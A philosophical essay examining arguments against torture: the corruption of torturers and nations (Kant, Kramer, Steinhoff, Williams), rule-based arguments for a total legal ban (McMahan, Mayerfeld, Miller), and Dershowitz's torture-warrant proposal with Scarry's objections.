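If McMahan is mistaken, the bomber keeps his right and the police wrong him by torturing him. They would owe him an explanation, and perhaps compensation, even though he tried to commit mass murder. Torturing him might still be permissible, because the lives at stake could override his right. Someone who believes torture is always wrong therefore has to show both that nobody can lose the right not to be tortured and that no number of deaths can outweigh it.

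## Whether damage to the torturer or the nation is the right reason

If a bomber has lost his right not to be tortured, an opponent of torture can still object to what torturing him does to the police or to the country they serve. Part of this objection's appeal is that it does not depend on the bomber's rights. But even if torture does cause this damage, the damage may be the wrong reason to object. Like the sister's hurt over her diary, the damage to a nation may result from the wrong rather than explain it.

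### Lost souls and broken values

In *How to Argue Against Torture* (2009), the computer scientist Bernard Chazelle agrees that a society that allows torture loses its soul and shames its members. But he thinks this explains why torture is wrong no better than "it makes you a bad person" explains why murder is wrong. Murderers are bad people only because of what they do to those they kill, so someone who could not see what was wrong with murder would learn nothing from that explanation. Chazelle distrusts any sentence that ends with "therefore torture is evil" and would rather start from the premise that torture is evil. He also says that torture dehumanises the torturer and society as well as the victim, but he can consistently treat this as a result of torture's evil.

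Nathan Bloom, a University of Chicago student, objected more angrily in the student newspaper, the Chicago Maroon, during the American debate over the Justice Department's interrogation memos. He complained that people kept asking what torture meant for their values and their democracy, but nobody asked what it had meant for Khalid Sheikh Mohammed and Abu Zubaydah, the prisoners whom Americans had waterboarded. "We torture others and then we agonize over our own fate," he wrote. Bloom thought that if torture was ever justified, it was almost certainly justified in the case of these two men. But he held that torture is horrific because it hurts so much, and that talk of damaged values makes it easier to forget the people who were tortured. He added that Christian authorities had once convinced themselves that they were improving the souls of the heretics they tortured, so concern for souls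 does not prevent cruelty.

Bloom's complaint is fair only to some writers. Sartre wrote about France's disgrace, but he did so in an introduction to Alleg's account of his own torture, and Waldron says that the main objection should concern the people who suffer. Appeals to national character can also persuade, since readers who feel nothing for a captured terrorist may still care what their own country is becoming. But a reason that persuades people need not be what makes the act wrong. Parents sometimes tell a small child not to hit others because the others will hit back, and hope that he will understand the real reason later.

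### Kant on cruelty to animals

Immanuel Kant gave the best-known argument of this kind, though it concerns animals. He thought we owe duties only to beings who can reason, so we owe nothing directly to a dog. He nevertheless condemned cruelty to animals, because it dulls people's feeling for their suffering and so weakens a disposition that helps them treat other people well. Kant thought people should even be grateful for the long service of an old horse or dog, as if it were a member of the household, but he considered this a duty to themselves, not to the animal.

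The causal form of the corruption argument has the same structure as Kant's argument against cruelty to dogs, with a prisoner in place of the dog, so it faces the same criticisms. One, made in the doctoral dissertation *Reconsidering the Status of Animals in Kant's Ethics* (2004), is that Kant relies on a claim about human psychology that may not be true. If a man could beat his dog every evening and remain gentle with people, Kant's argument would give him no reason to stop.

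Another criticism is that if torture is wrong because it damages the torturer or the nation, the victim's protection is left to chance. *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Duties to Animals* compares the protection that indirect duties give animals to the protection we give a teddy bear. We should not rip the head off a teddy bear that somebody loves, but once nobody cares about it we may do as we like. A prisoner's protection should not depend on whether cruelty hardens his guards.

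Critics have also long asked whether Kant would have forbidden cruelty that served an educational purpose, a question that *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant* discusses. Torture could conceivably make people more humane, since few people in Greece or Argentina accept it. But even if the military governments there had made their citizens more humane by disgusting them with torture, it would be absurd to count this in the torturers' favour.

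The same article offers a more sympathetic reading, which links Kant's remarks to the duties people owe themselves because of their own dignity. On this reading, cruelty degrades the cruel person whether or not he later hurts anyone else, so the psychological facts matter much less. But the dog still has no claim of its own. Christine Korsgaard, a leading modern Kantian, tried to do better in *Fellow Creatures* (2018), but Müller (2022), in *Korsgaard's Duties towards Animals*, argues that her duties "towards" animals are still indirect. She keeps Kant's assumption that one being can owe a duty to another only if each can obligate the other.

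Kant argued against cruelty to animals from its effect on the person who is cruel, because he thought animals had no direct claim on us. He thought human beings, even criminals, did have such a claim. An opponent of torture who argues only from its effect on the torturer therefore treats the prisoner as Kant treated animals, but without Kant's reason for doing so.

### The dependence argument

Chazelle's remark about murder suggests a more general argument against anyone who thinks that corruption is the basic reason why torture is wrong:

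1. Torture corrupts people only because they grow used to doing, ordering or tolerating something wrong.
2. They can grow used to a wrong in this way only if torture is already wrong.
3. Therefore corruption cannot be what first makes torture wrong.

The first step is somewhat plausible. Nurses on a burns ward get used to causing pain and hearing people cry out, and nobody thinks this has corrupted them, because they are treating their patients. The conclusion is also quite modest, because corruption could still make torture worse, just as a father who teaches his son to steal wrongs the boy as well as the shopkeeper.

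One reply is that lawless habits do harm regardless of what makes torture wrong. Suppose a town bans alcohol for no good reason and its police drink in secret. They have to lie to inspectors and falsify the log, and after a few years they falsify it about other things too. Drinking was not wrong, but hiding it has corrupted them. The Israeli interrogators who lied in court for 16 years could have damaged the courts in the same way even if what they were hiding had not been wrong.

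This refutes the first step as it stands, but it is not enough to support the corruption argument. The damage in the town comes from secrecy and lawbreaking, so the police would have done as much harm by hiding illegal phone-tapping, and the town could prevent the harm by lifting the ban on torture. The Landau Commission hoped for something like this when it allowed interrogators to use moderate pressure. If lying were the only problem, legal torture would be unobjectionable.

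The numbness that torturers develop matters mostly because of what they may do next. Studies of Greek and Brazilian torturers describe ordinary recruits who became used to violence, and a defender might point out that such a man may be dangerous even if every prisoner he hurt was guilty. But suppose he goes home and beats his wife. If that is wrong because of what she suffers, it would be very strange to say that torturing the prisoner was wrong only because it led to her suffering, when the prisoner suffered too.

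Lukes's argument avoids the first step in a different way. It requires only that people hold every person sacred, whether or not their belief is true, so it is not circular. But it would apply equally to a people united by reverence for their king's portrait, who might suffer the same kind of damage if someone spat on it. It also would not condemn torturing foreigners in a country that held only its own citizens sacred. Lukes could add that persons really are sacred, but that would already be a reason not to torture anyone, and social unity would be a further benefit of acting on it.

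Damage to an institution can sometimes be the main thing wrong with an act. If a judge takes a bribe but gives the verdict he would have given anyway, he may have deprived nobody of a just result, and the main wrong is the damage to his office. Torture is different because the torturer is always hurting someone.

The constitutive form of the corruption argument makes no predictions, but it is more exposed to this difficulty. Wooldridge (2020), in *Moral Integrity and Interrogational Torture in the War on Terror*, argues that an official who tortures degrades his professional integrity and that of the institutions he represents. Professional integrity here depends on the principles an official takes on with the job, such as respect for persons and for human rights, and not on his private convictions. But torture betrays those principles only because it fails to respect the prisoner. Wooldridge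 does not claim to show that torture is wrong in every case, and his argument is best understood as an account of a second wrong, in addition to the wrong done to the prisoner, which officials commit and private kidnappers do not.

### Moral self-indulgence

Bloom accused a whole nation of self-concern, and philosophers have made a similar charge against individuals who refuse to do something terrible when refusing will lead to something worse. In one example, someone invites a man to kill a prisoner and tells him that, if he refuses, someone else will shoot that prisoner and several more. If he refuses so that the killing will not be his doing, a critic may accuse him of caring more about his own clean hands than about the people who will die. The critic could accuse a policeman of the same thing if he refuses to torture the bomber because it would stain him.

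Bernard Williams examined this charge in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence* (1981) and concluded that it is sometimes right, depending on the motive. A man who acts generously is self-indulgent if, instead of thinking about what someone needs, he thinks about his own generosity and enjoys the thought of expressing it. Williams compares a man who acts from great love for Isolde with one who may do the same thing, but to preserve his image of himself as a great Tristan. The second man is concerned with himself when he ought to be concerned with the other person.

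Williams then argues that integrity is not a motive. People show integrity when they act from their deepest concerns, and those concerns are about things other than integrity. The thought "not through me" is not a motive by itself either, since whoever has it must have some further reason for not doing the act. That reason may be fear of pollution, which can be a kind of cowardice, or horror at what would happen to the victim. So a refusal alone does not show that someone is self-indulgent. Williams also counts it in a person's favour if he suffers for what he does.

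Paul Teitgen's refusal in Algiers shows why motives matter. His remark about getting lost in the torture business sounds like concern for himself and his officers. But his later letter to the minister mentioned the marks of torture on prisoners, so he seems to have worried because he clearly understood what he would be doing to someone else.

Williams deliberately left politics aside and wrote about individuals, but the same point applies to Ignatieff's claim that democracies cannot torture because of who they are. A citizen who says this must have some reason for wanting to belong to a country that does not torture. If the reason is what torture does to prisoners, the charge of self-indulgence fails, but the country's identity is no longer the basic explanation. If the reason is only that he likes to think well of his country, Bloom is right about him.

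People who torture can be self-indulgent too. Williams points out that even a utilitarian may care more about his image as a virtuous utilitarian than about anyone he helps. Wolfendale (2019), in *The Making of a Torturer*, writes that democracies present torture as an act that individuals commit for important moral values, and that this shapes how torturers see their work. An interrogator who admires himself for being willing to bear the guilt on everyone's behalf treats the prisoner's agony as an event in his own moral life. So the charge of self-indulgence does not by itself favour either side in the ticking-bomb case.

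### Kramer on the torturer's integrity

McMahan dismisses the idea that torture undermines the torturer's humanity as unserviceable. Matthew Kramer, a legal philosopher at Cambridge, has done the most to make it usable. In *Torture and Moral Integrity*, Kramer (2014) distinguishes reasons that focus on the interests or inviolability of possible victims from reasons that focus on the moral integrity of possible torturers. He thinks the two are compatible and that considerations about the victim are decisive in most cases. He accepts Sussman's idea of forced self-betrayal and adds that severe pain takes over the victim's mind. Because he does not neglect the victim, Chazelle and Bloom's complaints do not apply to him. He uses a torturer-centred account to fill what he sees as a gap.

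Kramer illustrates the gap with an example adapted from Steinhoff. A man attacks a young woman and starts to tear off her clothes. She stamps on his foot several times with a stiletto heel, and he lets go in agony while she escapes. Kramer counts this as a kind of torture and thinks it plainly permissible. Yet she may have broken bones in his foot, and an interrogator might do less damage. If only the tortured person's interests mattered, Kramer argues, we could not explain why her act is permissible while interrogational torture never is.

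His explanation is that she wants her attacker to stop doing something, while an interrogator wants his prisoner to do something. The attacker can stop in many ways, such as running off or falling over. Very few of the things a prisoner could do would count as telling the police where the bomb is, so an interrogator has to control him far more closely. Kramer (2017), in *On Political Morality and the Conditions for Warranted Self-Respect*, describes this control as godlike. Someone who uses another person's pain to direct him so closely claims a power that no human being should claim over another, and so stains his own moral integrity.

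Kramer also wants his account to cover monstrous victims. He imagines that the Allies had caught Josef Mengele, the Auschwitz doctor, and that a court was deciding his punishment. Kramer thinks that Mengele deserved torture and that his interest in avoiding pain counted for nothing. But he argues that Mengele still had a right not to be tortured, because officials who gave in to the desire for revenge would have degraded themselves and their legal system. Kramer adds that anyone who enjoys another person's agony treats it as a plaything and shows that his own life and successes are not enough for him.

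Kramer holds that a government's foremost responsibility is to create conditions in which every citizen can be warranted in respecting himself. People reasonably take pride or shame in their society, so officials who torture also reduce the self-respect to which its members are entitled. This is a constitutive form of the corruption argument because it concerns the self-respect citizens are entitled to feel, whatever they actually feel.

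When Kramer calls torture always impermissible, he means that it always breaches a duty, even if a weightier duty requires it. Someone who breaks a lunch engagement to help an injured pedestrian does what is best, but in Kramer's sense he acts impermissibly and owes his friend an apology. In a rare catastrophe, torture might likewise be an official's best option, but he would still have done a serious wrong, and Kramer thinks he should be punished for it.

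### Steinhoff's objections

Steinhoff begins his review, *Matthew H. Kramer, Torture and Moral Integrity*, by observing that, as Kramer uses the words, it would also be absolutely impermissible to prevent a genocide by pinching an innocent person's nose. On these terms, if an official has a still weightier duty to torture, refusing to torture is impermissible too. Steinhoff compares this to a lawgiver who commands and forbids the same act, lets both orders stand, and so must be either irrational or sadistic.

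Kramer can answer that duties sometimes conflict through bad luck rather than malice. But Steinhoff is right that "absolute" suggests a stronger prohibition than Kramer defends, since on Kramer's theory a duty to keep a promise is absolute in the same sense. Steinhoff is not a neutral critic, because he defends some torture himself. In the most extreme emergency, though, the two could agree that an official should torture, while disagreeing about whether he had done wrong and should be punished.

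Steinhoff's main objection is that Kramer asserts, without argument, that controlling someone through pain is arrogant. Police officers who point their guns at a suspect and order him to lie on the ground use his fear of injury and death to direct his movements in detail, yet hardly anyone thinks this stains their integrity. Kramer might reply that pain differs from fear, but Steinhoff finds no argument for this in the book. He also ridicules the comparison with gods. Officers who twist a kidnapper's arm to find his victim would not need to if they were omniscient. In his words, they "tortured because they are no gods and know it".

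He then imagines a sadist named Frankenstein who has altered his body so that he can swallow a woman alive and digest her slowly. She uses a device that causes pain on the wall of his stomach to make him put a finger down his throat and vomit. She is using pain to make him act, as Kramer's interrogator does, but it is ridiculous to accuse her of playing God. In another story, an evil god threatens to destroy the world unless Eve eats an apple that will give her godlike powers. Steinhoff thinks that she does nothing wrong by eating it.

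The story of Eve is a weak objection, because Kramer objects to domination, and she gains power without using it to dominate anyone. The joke about omniscience also fails, since a tyrant can claim complete power over people without being able to read their minds. The woman in the stomach is a much better counterexample, because her case shows that the difference between making someone act and making him stop cannot explain why torture is arrogant. The police example supports the same conclusion, although lying down at gunpoint is quick and painless, and the suspect keeps his wits.

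Kramer's argument also has a weakness that Steinhoff does not mention. Kramer assumes that interrogational torture is always wrong and tries to explain why. McMahan thinks that torturing the guilty bomber may wrong nobody, so he would deny that there is anything to explain in that case. Kramer's account may appeal to people who already share his conviction, but it gives McMahan little reason to change his mind.

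The case of Mengele is not much stronger. If his pain counted for nothing, a prison dentist who pulled out his tooth without anaesthetic, just to save trouble, would have done nothing to him that mattered. Most people would disagree. Kramer could say that the dentist disgraces himself, but the simpler explanation is that even Mengele's pain mattered, and then a victim-centred account may explain on its own why torturing him is wrong. If Kramer is right that Mengele's pain did not matter, torturing him looks like Thompson's lie to the person who pries, which may be shameful although that person has no grounds for complaint.

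Kramer's comparisons also suggest that arrogance does not explain how wrong torture is. He thinks a government shows the same kind of arrogance when it uses subsidies or tax exemptions to steer people towards better lives. He admits that torture is usually far worse, but the obvious reason is the prisoner's suffering, which a purely torturer-centred account leaves out.

His account would be more convincing if he said the arrogance lies in causing agony to someone wholly in one's power. That would distinguish an interrogator from the woman in Frankenstein's stomach, who is herself in his power, and from the woman with the stiletto heel, whose attacker can let go and run. It would also explain why an interrogator should be ashamed even if nobody ever finds out. But the torturer's disgrace would then depend on his victim's helplessness and pain.

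## Whether bad effects can support a ban without exceptions

Suppose the police torture a guilty bomber in secret, he tells them the truth, and they save a city. Someone who opposes torture only because of its results seems to have no objection to this. One reply is that we should judge the rule rather than the single act. A government cannot permit only the successful cases, because officials will apply whatever rule it chooses to every prisoner they suspect. A rule that forbids all torture may have better results than one that allows a little, even though it forbids a few acts that would have done good.

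### Rules and exceptions

Surgical teams count their sponges before closing a wound, in case they have left one inside the patient. Suppose a hospital let surgeons skip the count whenever they were sure nothing was missing. This would avoid some unnecessary counts, but a surgeon who has left a sponge behind is usually sure he hasn't, so the hospital would also lose the count in the cases that need it. An exception for patients who are bleeding to death would do much less harm, because everyone in the room can see whether it applies.

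Allowing torture only of people who certainly know about a bomb is like the exception for confident surgeons. Interrogators who torture an innocent man often believe he is guilty, so the condition would not stop them.

Rare disasters count against a rule that permits torture, just as rare rescues count in its favour. Mayerfeld gives the example of the prisoner Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, whom CIA agents or their Egyptian partners tortured until he said that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda to use weapons of mass destruction. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, relied on this claim when he argued for war at the United Nations in February 2003, and al-Libi later retracted it. The United States might have invaded Iraq anyway, but a defender of torture who counts the hypothetical rescue of a city should also count a war that torture helped to start.

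Stephen's Web's *Simple Ethics* makes a bolder claim, that some rules matter so much to a society that no single breach could be worth losing them, however justified it seemed. It argues that people need to feel secure, and that the slightest possibility of torture undermines this. But one breach seldom destroys a rule. Courts still function despite a good deal of perjury, and Australia still forbade torture after the Sydney police beat the car thief. The lives that an act of torture would save therefore have to be weighed against the damage that one act would do to the rule, which may be slight.

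### McMahan's case for a total legal ban

McMahan thinks that a bomber can make himself liable to torture, so his argument for a ban does not depend on the bomber's rights. He says that if everyone obeyed the law on torture, it should permit torture only in the rare cases where it is justified. But officials considering torture judge their own cases. Those with unjust aims usually think their aims are just, and those who know their aims are unjust will claim a justification anyway. Even officials with good aims are tempted to see an emergency where there is none. Nobody could enforce a law that permitted only justified torture, because states protect their own torturers and other countries can do little to punish a powerful state.

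McMahan adds that torture has very rarely been justified in history. Cruel people lack decent people's reluctance to torture, so anything that makes torture easier mostly helps the cruel. Some Americans think their country could safely allow itself a narrow exception, but McMahan replies that a government that tortures loses any power to restrain others, like someone who defends vegetarianism while eating a steak. He therefore wants states to give up the means of torture as well as the practice. They should not train or equip interrogators to torture, and they should punish torturers harshly even if a superior approved. He does not expect this to end torture, only to give governments stronger reasons to avoid it.

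McMahan gives no figures for how rarely torture has been justified, but Mayerfeld reports a small piece of evidence. In 2007 the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel published the cases of eight Palestinians whom Israeli interrogators had tortured. In five cases the government replied that it had suspected the prisoner of involvement in attacks that might happen very soon. Prosecutors later charged four of the five, but none with planning an attack that was still to come when he was arrested. A campaign group chose the cases, so they are not a fair sample, but the state's own charges did not match its justification.

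McMahan compares the ban with gun control. If a country could get rid of most of its handguns, people would be much safer, although occasionally someone would die for lack of a gun to use against an armed criminal. McMahan thinks we should accept this for the sake of the policy. It would be irrational to want a better defence against attack if having it made an attack far more likely. The comparison explains well why a good rule can lead to some deaths, but it fails in one respect. Gun control removes the means of self-defence, while an official holding a bomber still has the means to torture him. The ban works only if the official obeys it, and he may later find that people died because he did.

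McMahan imagines officials who refrained from torture and then learned that their prisoner had known about an attack that killed thousands. He would tell them that they did what they ought to have done, given what they reasonably believed. In the great majority of situations that would have looked the same to them, torture would have been unnecessary or useless. They were unlucky, and they could not have had the certainty that might have justified torture.

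This answer is good for most officials, but it depends on their being uncertain. The Sydney police had good evidence against the car thief, and if they had refrained and the child had died, McMahan could not have told them that they had no way of knowing. He admits that his answer fits most occasions but not all. In a true ticking-bomb case, he thinks, people would not consult the law or moral theory, and we need not fear that scruples would stop them from saving a city. His ban therefore does little harm in the extreme case, because he expects officials to break it.

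### Whether the moral ban should be total too

Mayerfeld thinks McMahan's reasons support a total moral ban as well as a legal one. If officials would abuse a legal exception, they would also abuse a widely shared belief that it is sometimes right to break the law. James Marks, a retired American general, told CNN in 2005 that torture should be against the law. But when asked whether he would torture a prisoner to save a soldier or rescue children, he said "I'd stick a knife in somebody's thigh in a heartbeat." Mayerfeld also argues that anyone who believes he is facing a ticking bomb is very probably wrong, and that this alone is a strong reason never to torture.

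The argument gives officials an excellent reason to distrust themselves, and perhaps gives philosophers a reason to be careful about what they publish. But a belief can be true even if it is dangerous for people to hold it. McMahan considers whether morality might require us to teach that torture is always wrong even though it is not. He concedes that a world where people held this mistaken belief and did not torture would be better than one where they held the right belief and went on torturing. But he doubts that we face this choice, because he expects his practical argument to persuade ordinary people better than high-minded doctrine would.

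### Where law and morality differ

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seumas Miller also combines a total legal ban with the view that torture is occasionally justified. He says that the law must cover many people and situations with one rule, while morality can take account of every detail. A skilled driver in a good car on an empty road may be safer at ten kilometres an hour over the limit than most drivers are below it, but he still has to pay the fine. A soldier might be right to desert to look after his dangerously ill wife, but no army should write that exception into its law. A court convicted shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating their cabin boy, and the authorities then reduced their sentence. Perjury is perhaps the closest comparison, since a lie in court might be justified in an extreme situation, but nobody proposes to legalise perjury in emergencies.

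Miller thinks that an official who faces a real emergency should torture the terrorist and then lose his job, stand trial and go to prison for, say, one day. Crooked Timber's *The ticking bomb problem* (2004) argues that the torturer should turn himself in at once and plead guilty, because a situation grave enough to justify torture is grave enough to go to jail for. Few people would be tempted to follow that example. Miller's token sentence would deter less, though losing a career is a considerable penalty. If officials learn that a successful torturer spends one day in prison, the law has acquired an unwritten exception.

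Steinhoff argues that legal torture need not become an institution, since the right to kill in self-defence has not produced professional killers. Miller replies that this is true of private citizens, but that police killing to protect other people has led to snipers, with their own training and procedures. Torture to save lives would nearly always be police or military work, so snipers are the closer comparison.

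### What competent torture requires

Jean Maria Arrigo wrote *A utilitarian argument against torture interrogation of terrorists* (2004) for officials and scientists who judge policies by their results and are not persuaded by appeals to duty. She drew on criminology, the study of organisations, history and her own interviews with military professionals. She thinks a state that tortures would need torturers, doctors and secret research. Anyone who weighs up torture has to include the cost of these every year, whether or not the state catches a bomber.

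According to O'Rourke and colleagues, Arrigo found that official torture damages medicine and research as well as the police, the courts and the army. For example, she says research into torture gives scientists cover for illegal experiments with other aims. She cites MKULTRA, the CIA's secret project on mind control, and the US Department of Energy's radiation studies. Official inquiries found criminal research on human beings in both. The radiation studies had nothing to do with interrogation, so these examples are better evidence about secret research in general than about torture.

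The ticking-bomb case leaves out these harms. In a passage that Mayerfeld quotes, Henry Shue complains that philosophers add certainties that real interrogators lack and remove the harm that real torture does: "Idealization adds sparkle, abstraction removes dirt." Someone who compares rules by their results has to count these harms, including the risk of what Luban calls a torture culture, because a rule that permitted torture would create that risk.

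### Always wrong for practical purposes

Michael Davis concludes from facts like these that every act of torture is absolutely wrong "for moral agents like us." He grants that we can imagine cases in which torture would be right, but holds that no such case has happened or ever will.

Miller objects that some justified cases have already happened, such as police beating kidnappers or thieves to rescue children. He also thinks Davis needs to say how much weight torture has against other evils. People who hold Davis's view might disagree about whether saving ten people from an ordinary bomb would justify torture, and until they say what would be enough, we cannot check whether such a case has ever happened. If saving one child is enough, the Sydney case may refute Davis. If it takes a million lives, probably nothing in history refutes him, but he then gives torture so much weight that his view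 is hard to tell apart from an absolute prohibition. He would also have to justify that weight, and the rarity of ticking bombs cannot justify it.

### Torture warrants

Alan Dershowitz, the American lawyer, turns the argument from results against the ban. While teaching in Israel in the late 1980s, he found that people defended the routine use of force on prisoners by appealing to the ticking bomb. As Dershowitz (2004), in *Tortured Reasoning*, recalls, he asked why they did not limit it to that case and make interrogators obtain a judge's permission first. He says that he opposes torture and wants as little of it as possible. His argument runs as follows:

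1. Democracies torture in secret now, and would certainly do so to prevent mass murder, whatever the law says.
2. The real choice is therefore between torture that junior officials carry out in secret and torture that a named and responsible person has approved in writing.
3. A requirement for approval adds a check that does not exist now, so it would probably make torture rarer, milder and shorter.

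Dershowitz wrote in an early column, quoted in *Torture Warrants and the Rule of Law*, "If we are to have torture, it should be authorized by the law." The Nation's *The Torturer’s Apprentice* gives some of the terms of his proposal. The courts could not use what the prisoner revealed to prosecute him, and interrogators could use only methods that would not kill him, such as pushing sterile needles under the prisoner's nails. In a 2006 interview with New Hampshire Public Radio, Dershowitz said that the president should have to sign the warrants. In *Warming Up to Torture*, he responds to the objection that there would be no time by saying that a judge could issue a preliminary warrant within minutes and examine the case fully later.

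Dershowitz supports the third step with the history of phone-tapping. In the early 1960s the attorney general could approve a national security wiretap on his own authority, and the Kennedy administration tapped Martin Luther King's phones. Dershowitz thinks no judge today would allow this on such weak evidence. He also points out that American law sometimes tolerates torture already. In 1984 a federal appeals court considered the case of Jean Leon, a kidnapper whom police had choked until he told them where his victim was. The judges said they did not wish to sanction force, but described the police as "concerned officers acting in a reasonable manner".

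Dershowitz's argument is a serious challenge to anyone who defends the ban by its results. If warrants reduced torture, a rule with exceptions would be better by the defender's own standard, so the defender has to dispute that warrants would reduce it.

Elaine Scarry (2004), in *Five Errors in the Reasoning of Alan Dershowitz*, notes that the secret American court that approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents had refused one warrant in 25 years, out of an estimated 25,000 requests. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because government lawyers might not submit weak requests. Dershowitz says they did not ask to tap the phones of Zacarias Moussaoui, whom the authorities had detained before September 11 after he behaved suspiciously at a flying school, because they expected a refusal. But a judge with a few minutes to decide on a torture warrant, hearing only from frightened officials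 that a bomb is about to explode, is unlikely to refuse.

Scarry also doubts that warrants would make anyone accountable. Officials who tortured without a warrant would be as hard to catch as they are now, and those with a warrant could use it as a defence. She notes that search warrants have historically protected officers from claims of trespass. A warrant requirement might also increase torture, though Dershowitz says he cannot see how it could. Some officials refrain now because torture is illegal, and they might apply for a warrant if they could.

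Both sides cite Israel's experience. Miller calls it evidence against warrants, but Dershowitz says that Israel rejected his proposal and its judges were horrified by it. Israel gave interrogators general permission, without a judge's approval in each case, so its failure to limit torture is evidence against legal permission but not a direct test of warrants. Dershowitz adds that the open permission of 1987 allowed the Supreme Court to confront the methods and forbid them in 1999.

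Scarry's best argument is about courage. Dershowitz asks his audiences whether someone who could save a city by torturing would do it, and most people say yes. Scarry thinks as many would say yes if he asked whether that person would go to prison to save the city. If so, the person needs no promise of immunity. The risk of prison also tests how sure she is. If she is confident enough to torture a man but not to risk her own freedom, she ought to doubt whether he knows anything. A warrant removes this test. In terms of the surgical example, the ban puts the risk of overconfidence on the person who is overconfident.

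Scarry reports a similar view from Shue, who would keep the ban and, if the unlikely case ever happened, make the torturer convince a jury that it was exceptional. Dershowitz calls relying on juries naive, because no jury would convict an official who found the bomb, even if his evidence had been weak, while an official who had excellent evidence but was mistaken might go to prison. He is right that this would punish bad luck. A warrant, however, would leave the innocent prisoner to bear all the harm of a mistake, and it seems fairer that the person who chose to take the risk should bear some of it.

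### Keeping the rule when breaking it would do better

The classic objection to rule-based arguments is that they seem to require people to obey a rule even when they can see that breaking it would do more good, which critics call rule worship. Suppose an official knows that torturing this bomber will save the city, that nobody will find out, and that the ban will be as strong tomorrow as it is today. If the ban matters only because of its results, he has no reason to obey it, just as a surgeon has no reason to stop and count sponges while a patient bleeds to death.

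A defender of rules can answer that officials calculate the effects of torture badly and do better if they never try. That is good advice for nearly all of them, but it leaves open whether the rare official who calculated correctly did wrong. A bolder answer is that an act is wrong whenever the best set of rules would forbid it, even if the act itself does good. On this view, that official did wrong. But if rules matter only because of their results, it is hard to see why a rule should be followed when everyone agrees that following it will have worse results. Someone may think it should, perhaps because it is unfair to exempt oneself from a rule that others obey, but that reason against torture does not depend on its results.

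The objection is much weaker against an argument about what the law should be. If the law forbids an act, the state threatens to punish people for it, and it has to make that threat in advance, to good and bad officials alike. Calling an act wrong means that the person who did it ought not to have done it. Some wrong acts should be legal. A man who mocks his dying brother behaves terribly, for example, but the police should leave him alone. An act that the law should forbid can also be right, as Miller thinks the soldier's desertion might be. Breaking a good law may itself be a small wrong, though Miller doubts that illegality alone has any moral weight, and it could hardly outweigh saving a city.

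McMahan's argument therefore supports a law without exceptions, but it allows that an official who broke that law to save a city acted rightly. The argument also assumes that unjustified torture is a grave wrong, since the law is meant to prevent it. The harm that exceptions would do cannot explain why unjustified torture is a grave wrong.

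## Which argument covers every use of torture

Good results on average can justify a law against all torture, but an explanation of why torture is wrong has to apply to every act of it. Maier makes this point using the case of Tasneem Khalil, a Bangladeshi journalist whose interrogators swore at him while they beat him. The insults may be part of why his torture was wrong, but they cannot explain what is wrong with torture as such, because another torturer might be polite. Several objections to torture have the same limitation, since they depend on something that is present only in some cases.

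The table shows whether each argument applies to each of the six cases. "Yes" means that the argument gives some reason against the act, even if that reason is too weak to settle the matter. "Depends" means that the case leaves out a fact the argument needs, such as whether the prisoner is guilty. "Hardly" means that the effect would be very small.

| Argument | Innocent man | Guilty bomber | Undiscovered act | Private kidnapper | Routine regime | Guards |
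|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False information | Usually | No | Depends | Seldom | Depends | No |
| Innocent victims | Yes | No | Depends | Yes | Depends | Depends |
| New enemies | If known | If known | Hardly | Hardly | Hardly | Likely |
| Corruption, causal form | Likely | Likely | Hardly | No | Hardly | Likely |
| Corruption, constitutive form | Yes | Disputed | Yes, if the state is responsible | No | Disputed | Yes |
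| A rule without exceptions | Yes | In law | In law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Torturer-centred account | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Victim-centred account | Yes | Disputed | Yes, unless he is liable | Yes | Yes, unless he is liable | Yes |

### The innocent man and the guards

Almost every argument condemns the torture of the innocent man, but some do so better than others. He may invent a hiding place for the weapons to stop the pain, but if he keeps saying that he knows nothing, he gives his interrogators no false information. Torturing him is still useless, but many useless acts are harmless, and this one is terrible because of what it does to him.

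The guards ask no questions, so they get no false information. They may make enemies, especially if they want to terrify others, because those people must then know about the torture. Their defenders might answer that terror also keeps enemies quiet, which may be true for some years.

A consequentialist can condemn the guards more simply by counting the prisoners' pain as a bad result, which applies to all six cases. But Seumas Miller observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that someone who adds up pleasures and pains must also count the torturers' pleasure. If enough sadists enjoyed watching, the total could favour torturing a few innocent people. The consequentialist may reply, probably correctly, that such a crowd would soon become dangerous. But it would be odd if the prisoners' protection depended on that danger or on how many people enjoyed watching.

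### The undiscovered act

Suppose an official tortures a pickpocket to find out where he has hidden a purse. The pickpocket is guilty and tells the truth, the official never tortures anyone again, and nobody else finds out. Only the pickpocket has a new grievance, no colleague learns from the official's example, and no judge has to ignore an injury.

People who object to torture because of its effects can say that the official could not have known how it would end. He risked being discovered and getting a taste for torture, much as a drunk driver risks killing someone even if he gets home safely. This reply partly works, because it shows that the official was reckless. But an official who was very discreet and knew himself well would have taken a much smaller risk, and the pickpocket would have suffered just as much.

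The constitutive form of the corruption argument does better because secrecy does not defeat it. Kramer distinguishes the self-respect people feel from the self-respect the facts justify. A man may be proud of his family firm without knowing that his brother has been cheating the customers for years, and his pride is mistaken even if he never finds out. Citizens who are proud that their country does not torture are mistaken in the same way if it tortures in secret.

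The constitutive form requires the act to be in some sense the country's own. Kramer's claim covers anyone who tortures on behalf of a government, including a private contractor. If a minister secretly ordered the torture of the pickpocket, the country's citizens have reason to be ashamed. If the official defied his orders, and his superiors would have sent him to prison had they known, the citizens could reasonably say that the disgrace was his alone. The constitutive form therefore covers secret torture, but it may not cover torture by an official acting entirely on his own.

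A torturer-centred account applies to a torturer whether or not he feels remorse, and an official who feels none may be worse than one who does. Remorse does not show that an act was wrong. Albie Sachs, whom the South African police tortured, describes how a police torturer named Benzien wept when the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission made him confront what he had done. McMahan replies that a soldier from a just war would probably weep too if he had to show a dead man's family how he had bayoneted him.

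The victim-centred account easily explains why torturing the pickpocket is wrong. He stole a purse, but torture is out of all proportion to that theft, so he has not made himself liable to it.

### The private kidnapper

When a kidnapper tortures his victim, his society condemns him and sends him to prison, so it is hard to see what the torture has corrupted. It might corrupt a smaller society, such as a gang whose members grow more brutal by watching him, but he may not have a gang.

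The better reply is that the corruption argument was only ever about torture by states, as the Convention's definition is. There is nothing wrong with that limit, but the argument then identifies an additional wrong that officials commit and does not explain the wrong that officials and the kidnapper both commit.

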